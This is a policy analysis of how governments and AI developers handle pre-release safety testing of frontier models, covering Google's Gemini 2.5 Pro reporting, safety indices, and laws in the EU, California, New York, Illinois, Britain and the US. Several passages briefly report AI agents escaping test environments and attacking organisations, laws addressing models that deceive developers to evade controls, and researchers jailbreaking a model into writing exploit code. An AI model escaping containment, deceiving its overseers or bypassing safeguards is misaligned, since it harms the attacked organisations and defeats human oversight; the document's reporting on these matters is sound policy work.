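Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It gave the results of five automated checks, each as a percentage change from an older model. It listed tests for dangerous capabilities among those Google had run, but omitted their results and did not mention outside testers.

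Google added the missing results on 28 April and updated the card again on 9 May. The updated card shows that the March model solved 1 of 13 hard exercises in a test of autonomous hacking. The model had reached an internal warning level for cyber danger, which Google sets well below the level at which it considers a model a significant risk without further protection. Google now acknowledged using "third party external testers" but did not name them. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it reported only its own findings. Google's staff had run no open-ended tests of chemical risks, while the outside testers had covered chemistry, so readers could not see the findings of those who had examined these risks most closely.

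A longer report followed in late June. Outside groups had spent some weeks testing a version dated 6 May, six weeks after the public first got the model. They could turn its safety filters down or off, but they did not test the final version.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by PauseAI, a campaign group. The signatories included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's rights online. They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. They also asked it to name every government body and outside group that tests a model, and give the dates of testing (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

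Google replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments. It said its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after 25 March, though most readers would have taken its reply to mean that AISI had tested the model before release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its other testers.

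PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes two main charges. The first is that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because its first report came late and left out external testing. This is hard to prove, since Google said it had tested the model internally beforehand and the promise required outside results only "as appropriate". The second charge, that Google broke its promise to explain how governments were involved, is stronger. The Seoul text makes no exception for experimental releases, and reporters had asked Google directly. Google could point out that the text sets no deadline, but it took almost five months to give an answer that needed only one sentence.

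The episode also exposed a weakness in the promises themselves. None of them prevented Google from waiting until hundreds of millions of people had a model before giving it to Britain's institute, even though Google DeepMind is based in London.

### The other companies

PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had singled out Google because of its London base and was concerned about other companies too. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July without a report. Meta published one for Llama 4, but Nolan describes it as about as brief as Google's.

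The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fullest recent comparison of who tests which companies' models, and covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows each company's overall score and the outside testers the index lists for the company's leading model at the time of the study. Scores are out of 4.3, and a C is worth 2.0.

| Company | Model | Outside testers before release | Score |
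|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | AISI, CAISI and several private groups | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | 2.01 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Eight private groups | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM-5 | None | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | 0.87 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Not specified | 0.65 |
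| DeepSeek | V4 | No public mention | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Large 3 | No public mention | 0.33 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have a government tester in the table, though the others may have used one without disclosing it. Google has a better record than the table suggests. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given AISI early access, and the following month it signed a memorandum with AISI on safety research.

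Most of what is known about AISI's working arrangements comes from the companies. Anthropic gave it an unreleased version of Opus 4.7 for hacking tests and another for tests of misaligned behaviour, with the model's full reasoning. OpenAI let it examine prototype safeguards, the policy behind them and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Both companies can review what AISI wants to publish about this early testing and ask for redactions. OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards include about outside tests.

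OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester before a release was two to three weeks. That would cover AISI's automated tests and perhaps a round of manual work, but not the longest expert studies. OpenAI added that its own staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely before outsiders finished testing it. Meta's testers finished before its staff were using the model widely, which is better, but Meta did not say whether the testers were financially independent of it.

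Mistral and Z.ai broke their promises most clearly. Both signed in Seoul and so had to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but neither had done so 16 months later. xAI did publish a framework, but one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its tests, including no data on whether its model could speed up AI research. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the 16 original signatories, so it would be unfair to judge them by the promise made in Seoul. They also work under Chinese rules, which the institute explained to its reviewers so they would not assume Western disclosure habits.

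Microsoft and Amazon are harder to track because the index does not cover them. Inclusion depends largely on how a company's models rank on a public leaderboard, and Microsoft has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Other studies cover the two companies' written policies, which do not show whether any government has tested their own models before release.

### Scoring the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had accepted the American commitments of 2023. It split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

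OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average across the 16 companies was 53%. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model parameters, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores are weak evidence about testing before release. External red-teaming is one of 30 indicators, so if all the indicators count equally, a company that refused every outside tester would lose about three percentage points. No indicator covers government access to an unreleased model. The scores may also be too harsh, because only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company might protect its parameters well without disclosing how.

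Companies also promised safety frameworks in Seoul. METR (2025) counted nine new ones by March 2025, plus similar documents from IBM and Samsung, so most signatories produced something around the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of these documents and found little independent oversight in them. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Companies also tended to promise to develop protections later, which leaves outsiders little to check in advance.

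The Future of Life Institute's assessment is broader, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Its evidence included a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts graded the areas they knew and could weigh the indicators as they liked. Testing by outsiders before release is one of six indicators in the risk assessment area, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+, even though OpenAI had two governments testing its model and Google listed none. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are truthful.

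Its reviewers did find that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if a model came close to their danger thresholds, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The prisoner's dilemma would lead us to expect that kind of condition. These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to release a model whose risks a company cannot control. But the Seoul text also lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, so a company can loosen its framework without clearly breaking its word.

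All three studies mainly grade what companies have written down, so a developer can score well with an excellent framework while giving AISI only two days with a model, or score badly for publishing very little while cooperating fully in private. A better measure would record, for each major release, when AISI received the model, which version it received, what it found and what the company fixed. The parliamentarians asked Google for part of this information, and the science committee had asked the government for most of it in 2024.

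### Did voluntary access work?

Access grew quickly, which gives some reason for optimism. By the end of 2024 both Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing unreleased models with AISI, and they later gave it deeper access than a law drafted in 2023 would probably have required. They also kept cooperating after the American reporting duty ended, so fear of that rule cannot explain their behaviour.

A sceptic would answer that the arrangement worked only for willing companies, and on their terms. Companies decided which version to share and for how long, and kept a right to review what testers published about it. The best way to judge between these views is to look at what companies did when testing was inconvenient, and whether reluctant companies eventually agreed to it. Google was in a hurry to get Gemini 2.5 Pro "into more people's hands", and AISI got the model late. Two years after Seoul, seven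 of the nine companies in the index still listed no government tester for their leading model.

The companies willing to give AISI early access have generally built the most capable models, so AISI has seen more of the danger than a count of companies suggests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is an important exception. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral also release models that anyone can download, some of them only months behind closed models in hacking ability. Without early access, AISI can't check these models' safeguards until copies are in circulation.

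The sceptic's account therefore fits the record better, although it understates the serious testing of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that AISI achieved through voluntary access. That arrangement gave governments no way to make a company take part, or to stop one from withdrawing later.

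## What the law requires in Europe, the United States and Britain

No law on frontier models in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires developers to give a model to a government tester before release, and Britain has no law on frontier models. The EU comes closest, because its executive, the European Commission, has been able to demand a model and test it since August 2026, but developers can release a model without waiting for a test. The American states mostly require companies to publish their safety practices.

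The table compares these laws on the four meanings of mandatory testing. It lists the state's right to demand a model separately from a duty to have outsiders test models before release, because EU law gives the right but imposes no general duty.

| Law | Developer must test | Outsiders must test before release | State can demand the model | Developer must publish results | State can stop a release |
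|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only under a voluntary code, with exceptions | Yes, since August 2026 | Only under the code, where necessary | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but approves none in advance |
| California SB 53 | As its own published framework provides | No | No | Summary, by the day of release | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As its own published framework provides | No | No | Summary, by the day of release | No |
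| Illinois SB 315 (mostly from 2028) | As its own published framework provides | No, but an outsider audits compliance yearly | No | Summary, plus a redacted audit report | No |
| Britain | No | No | No | No | No |

### The EU's AI Act and its code

The AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which are capable enough that a fault or misuse could harm people across the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting order. Developers can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also apply the rules to models below the threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that a planned model will cross it.

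The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. A developer must evaluate its model, including by deliberately attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's preamble says developers should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market, but they may use their own staff or outsiders. A company can therefore comply with the Act itself without letting anyone else test its model.

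The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is more demanding. Independent experts wrote it, and a company can sign it to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a systemic-risk model. They can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed. They can also skip it if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint any. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

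The exception for safer models should not cover a model that has gained dangerous abilities. But the developer makes the comparison, before any outsider has tested the new model. The evaluator can be a private firm that the developer chooses and pays, although AISI would presumably qualify too. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the rules, normally receives a report on the model by launch, but not the model itself.

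By early August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on outside testing. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing has been a poor guide to what companies disclose. Meta's leading model had outside testers before release, but Mistral has not publicly mentioned any for its own model. Mistral may have used an exception or withheld its testers' names, and the public cannot tell which.

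The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If these do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or for deeper access, including to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

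The European Commission must decide case by case whether to use its power to test a model, and must give its reasons, so it will usually be testing models that are already available in Europe. A developer whose paperwork raises no concerns could go years without the Commission asking to test one of its models.

### The first enforcement case

Anthropic and OpenAI may be the first companies to face these powers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was interested in them. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The investigations would concern the summer's accidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet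 during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisation. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that some lawyers doubt the Act reaches that far. Timing may be another difficulty, because the Hugging Face breach came before the Commission could fine anyone, although the duties already applied.

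No court has decided how wide the exemption is, and the answer matters beyond these two companies. A model that has not yet launched is still in development, and companies can describe most of their work on it as research or testing. If the exemption is as wide as the doubters believe, the Commission may be unable to demand access to a model until it is on the market. If it is narrower, the Commission could use its access power to test some models before release, at least where it already has a reason to worry.

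### California after the veto

In 2024 California came close to passing a stronger law than any American state has now. The bill, SB 1047, could have exposed developers to lawsuits. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before release, developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage in specified ways, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and, from 2026, required a yearly outside audit.

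Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He was concerned that it was too broad and not appropriately based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that critics also objected to the fixed computing threshold, arguing that the bill could end up covering routine development while missing smaller models that gained worrying abilities through more efficient training.

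State legislators then turned from liability to transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later training as well as the original run, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

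A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

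California's law does not require a company to involve third parties. The company's framework must describe its approach to using them, but the company could presumably write that it relies on its own staff. The companies had promised much the same disclosure in Seoul, but California's attorney general can now take a company to court for failing to explain how far outsiders were involved.

If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above SB 53's threshold, the law would have barred Google from waiting 22 days to publish its first report on the model. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, even if the developer calls the release experimental, as Google did. Google would have had to summarise its results, and say how far outsiders had been involved, by the day of release. It could still have launched the model without giving it to AISI. Sharing a model with someone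 mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company can give AISI an early version without triggering the reporting duty.

A large developer that breaks its own framework also risks a penalty, which makes some of its safety promises enforceable. But the developer can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would probably not have stopped the companies that weakened their pledges to pause development.

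The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it can apply to. In the invented example of two rival firms, skipping a test was worth £50 million to each, so such a fine would hardly have affected their decisions, though several violations could cost more and a lawsuit would be bad publicity. A developer below the revenue threshold has to publish basic facts about its model but not its risk assessments, and the penalty section does not apply to it.

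An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to have an outsider check each year whether they were following their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added this requirement in 2025 but delayed it until 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final law omits the requirement.

### What California's officials will learn

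SB 53 also covers some risks that arise before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Staff who work on these risks can report a serious danger to the attorney general, and their employer may not punish them for it.

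California's narrow definition of a critical incident covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, actual catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that greatly increases the danger. The July break-in at Hugging Face killed and injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. An accident serious enough to interest the European Commission might therefore not have to be reported in California.

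*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the general approach of SB 53. It argues that AI changes so fast that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. The law lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own protections and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. But California's officials can only read a company's report and sue over a false statement. The law gives them no right to run the model to check the report. The paper accepts that the law is only a first step and that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

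### Models below the threshold

Critics' objection to SB 1047's computing threshold has become much more serious. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, notes a clarification that these figures include the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts.

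Such models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, regardless of their capabilities. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but the law would not have required a transparency report for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. A commenter on the forum post argues that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models exceeding the threshold. In that case, the law would still apply to the company but not to many of its models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and more likely to cover these models, though Anthropic has said that many of them used considerably less than 10²⁶.

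California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether people outside a company can verify that a model is covered, which is hard when the threshold is based on training compute. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. A threshold based on measured abilities would match a model's danger more closely, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the law applied. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to make any change.

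### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

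Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first state law to require yearly audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). All three states use the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and nearly the same list of topics for the framework. The Illinois figures in the table come from the bill as the state Senate passed it.

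| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement to develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state, much as it would need a licence. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services collects the statements, and the developers pay its costs. The office can write further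 rules on reporting and publication, so New York could require more detail about tests without a new law, but the act gives the office no power to demand a model.

The Illinois audit is the most substantial outside check in any of the three states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. It sees unredacted documents and any other material it reasonably needs, though the developer can require it to read them on company premises without taking copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

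NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the purpose of this kind of audit as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass easily, while one with an ambitious framework might fail. An auditor could argue that it needs to run the model to check the company's risk assessments, but the law does not explicitly give it that right. The audits are also yearly, so a company could launch several models between them and replace some before an auditor looked at the tests.

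An audit could still reveal that a company had skipped tests it promised to run, which would be hard to spot from a system card. California and New York require no independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois and California also protect staff who report a danger, but New York's law does not. Officials may learn of a rushed or ignored test most quickly from an employee who knows about it.

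According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. But the federal government, which conducted its own review of new models in 2026, has opposed state laws on frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could replace these state laws with stronger requirements or override them without replacing them.

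### Britain's missing bill

Britain's ministers planned a law on frontier models before Europe, the United States or Britain had one. In July 2024 the new Labour government announced in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. By September the technology department, DSIT, reportedly wanted the bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024).

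None of the companies had promised in Seoul to give AISI access to a model. A law that only made their commitments binding would have let Britain penalise a company such as Mistral for failing to publish a framework, but AISI would still have needed a developer's consent to test a model before release. To compel access, the law would have had to go beyond the commitments.

The institute's paper, written with people from industry, universities and civil society, supported a bill but advised against writing the existing commitments straight into law. It said some would be hard to turn into legal duties, and the right tests and thresholds were still uncertain. It urged the government not to rush and recommended that Parliament leave details such as thresholds and model access to expert bodies, which could update them as the technology changed.

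The paper argued most firmly that AISI should advise, develop tests and support outside assessors, but should not become a regulator, because it would lose the trust that lets it work with companies. Developers' reluctance to deal with the EU's AI Office gives this argument some support. But Parliament could give the legal power to a separate regulator, or temporarily to a minister, and let AISI do the technical work. Companies might then be more guarded with AISI, but this would not reduce cooperation from those that already give it no models.

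In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised legislation within a year. The Guardian reported the following February that ministers had delayed the bill until the summer. They wanted to align with the Trump administration, which had just repealed Biden's reporting order, and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June 2025 the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that also covered copyright. Musicians, writers and publishers were then fighting the government over whether companies could train models on their work without permission. A narrow bill on testing might have been easier to pass because it would have avoided that dispute.

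These reasons are weaker for testing than for regulation in general. Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving AISI unreleased models, so a duty to do so would have changed little for them except that they could no longer stop. It would have mattered more to the companies that gave AISI nothing, and a government seeking their investment had some reason to avoid a dispute with them. Ministers told the science committee in January 2025 that they would give AISI a basis in law, but twenty months later they had not done so.

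On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry of more than a year, with over 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee found existing law "patchy and confused", with many regulators but no single body to coordinate them. It also wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent harm, because developers can now pass liability on to the less powerful organisations that use their systems.

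The committee also found that regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block any that pose an unacceptable risk (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). This adds a human rights argument to the case that other committees had made on grounds of safety and security. Politicians took up that case again in November with proposals for a British law.

However, most of the committee's examples have little to do with AISI's work. They include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, software that wrongly flags workers for discipline, and facial recognition in public places. Many of these harms depend on who uses a system and on whom, so testing a general-purpose model before release would often miss them. A regulator set up mainly to prevent these harms would need different powers and staff to judge whether a new model could break into a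 power grid.

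## The United States government's review of new models in 2026

The United States had no federal law on frontier models in 2026 either, but its officials examined several models before release and twice kept a leading model from most of its customers. The Trump administration had revoked Biden's reporting order on its first day and described its own reviews as voluntary.

### Mythos and the agreements of May

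The United States government changed its approach after Anthropic decided not to sell its Claude Mythos Preview model widely. On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar models, and it was already discussing Mythos with American officials.

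Around the end of April the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings about the danger, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. The plan would have affected only developers that wanted to sell to the public sector.

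On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, giving it agreements with five leading developers. The new agreements mattered most for Microsoft and xAI, because there was little public evidence that any government had previously tested their models before release. Gold reported for CNN that Mythos had brought worries about AI and hacking to a tipping point and helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review.

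NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies could take part, and testers could work in classified settings. The announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no duty to delay a release or fix a fault.

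### What the June order provides

Trump was due to sign an executive order on reviewing new models on 21 May, but Roll Call (2026) reported that he postponed the signing that day because he disliked aspects of the order. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked draft under which companies could choose to submit a model for review up to 90 days before its wider release. Trump signed a version with a shorter window on 2 June.

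Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), selects models by their hacking ability alone. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring that ability and to set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. Developers therefore have to ask whether Trump's order applies to them, whereas they could work out from their own computing plans whether Biden's did.

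The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the federal government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

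Much of the press coverage, including Forlini's (2026) *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, counts the 30 days back from public release. Under the order, the period ends when the developer releases the model to its partners, so the public may get it more than 30 days after officials do. A developer that plans to give its partners a model on 1 September could give officials access from 2 August and release the model publicly in October. The 30 days are a maximum, so a two-day preview would also fit the order.

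The order does not specify which agencies may examine a model during the window. It does not mention CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report of a fight inside the White House over who should review the models. Officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, which helps explain Senator Budd's complaint that CAISI had stopped publishing.

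The order does not let officials approve or block a release. Its section on frontier models states that it cannot be used to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. But a later clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, including export control, which the Commerce Department used ten days after the order.

Trump's order invites access to models but compels nothing, whereas Biden's compelled reports but not access. The two are therefore less alike than the trade news site PPC Land suggested when it called Trump's order a full circle back to Biden's policy.

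### Two restricted releases

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of defenders. On 12 June the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On its face, the directive also shut out Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

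The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. It reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration.

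Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But it reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, and CAISI is part of the department whose secretary handled the restrictions. A ban on foreigners was in any case an odd response to a jailbreak, because Americans could use the same jailbreak.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 again, to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing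 power to help test them.

On 25 June, while Fable was still unavailable, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. Its source said officials were treating the model this way because it had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring, because the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

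OpenAI complied and opened the model to about 20 partners on 26 June. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month but had not expected them to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but confirms that it limited the launch at the government's request. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and network defenders.

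CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, according to the site's *Scoop* (2026). The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

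### How much choice the companies had

The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official pointed to the June order's ban on mandatory licensing and described all testing and meetings as voluntary.

This accurately describes the order, but it doesn't fit what happened to Anthropic. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes a public post in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fable was under a binding export control at the time, so Anthropic did need the government's permission to restore it.

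It is harder to say whether OpenAI complied voluntarily over GPT-5.6. No legal order is known to have backed the government's request, nobody has reported an explicit threat, and the claim that officials approved each customer comes from press reports. But the request came 13 days after the directive to Anthropic, so OpenAI knew what the government could do to a company's best model. OpenAI described its compliance as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests it expected to wait longer if it refused.

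The law firm Steptoe had read the June order as creating no immediate mandatory barriers for developers. That was right about the order, but developers also had to consider other ways the government could help or harm them.

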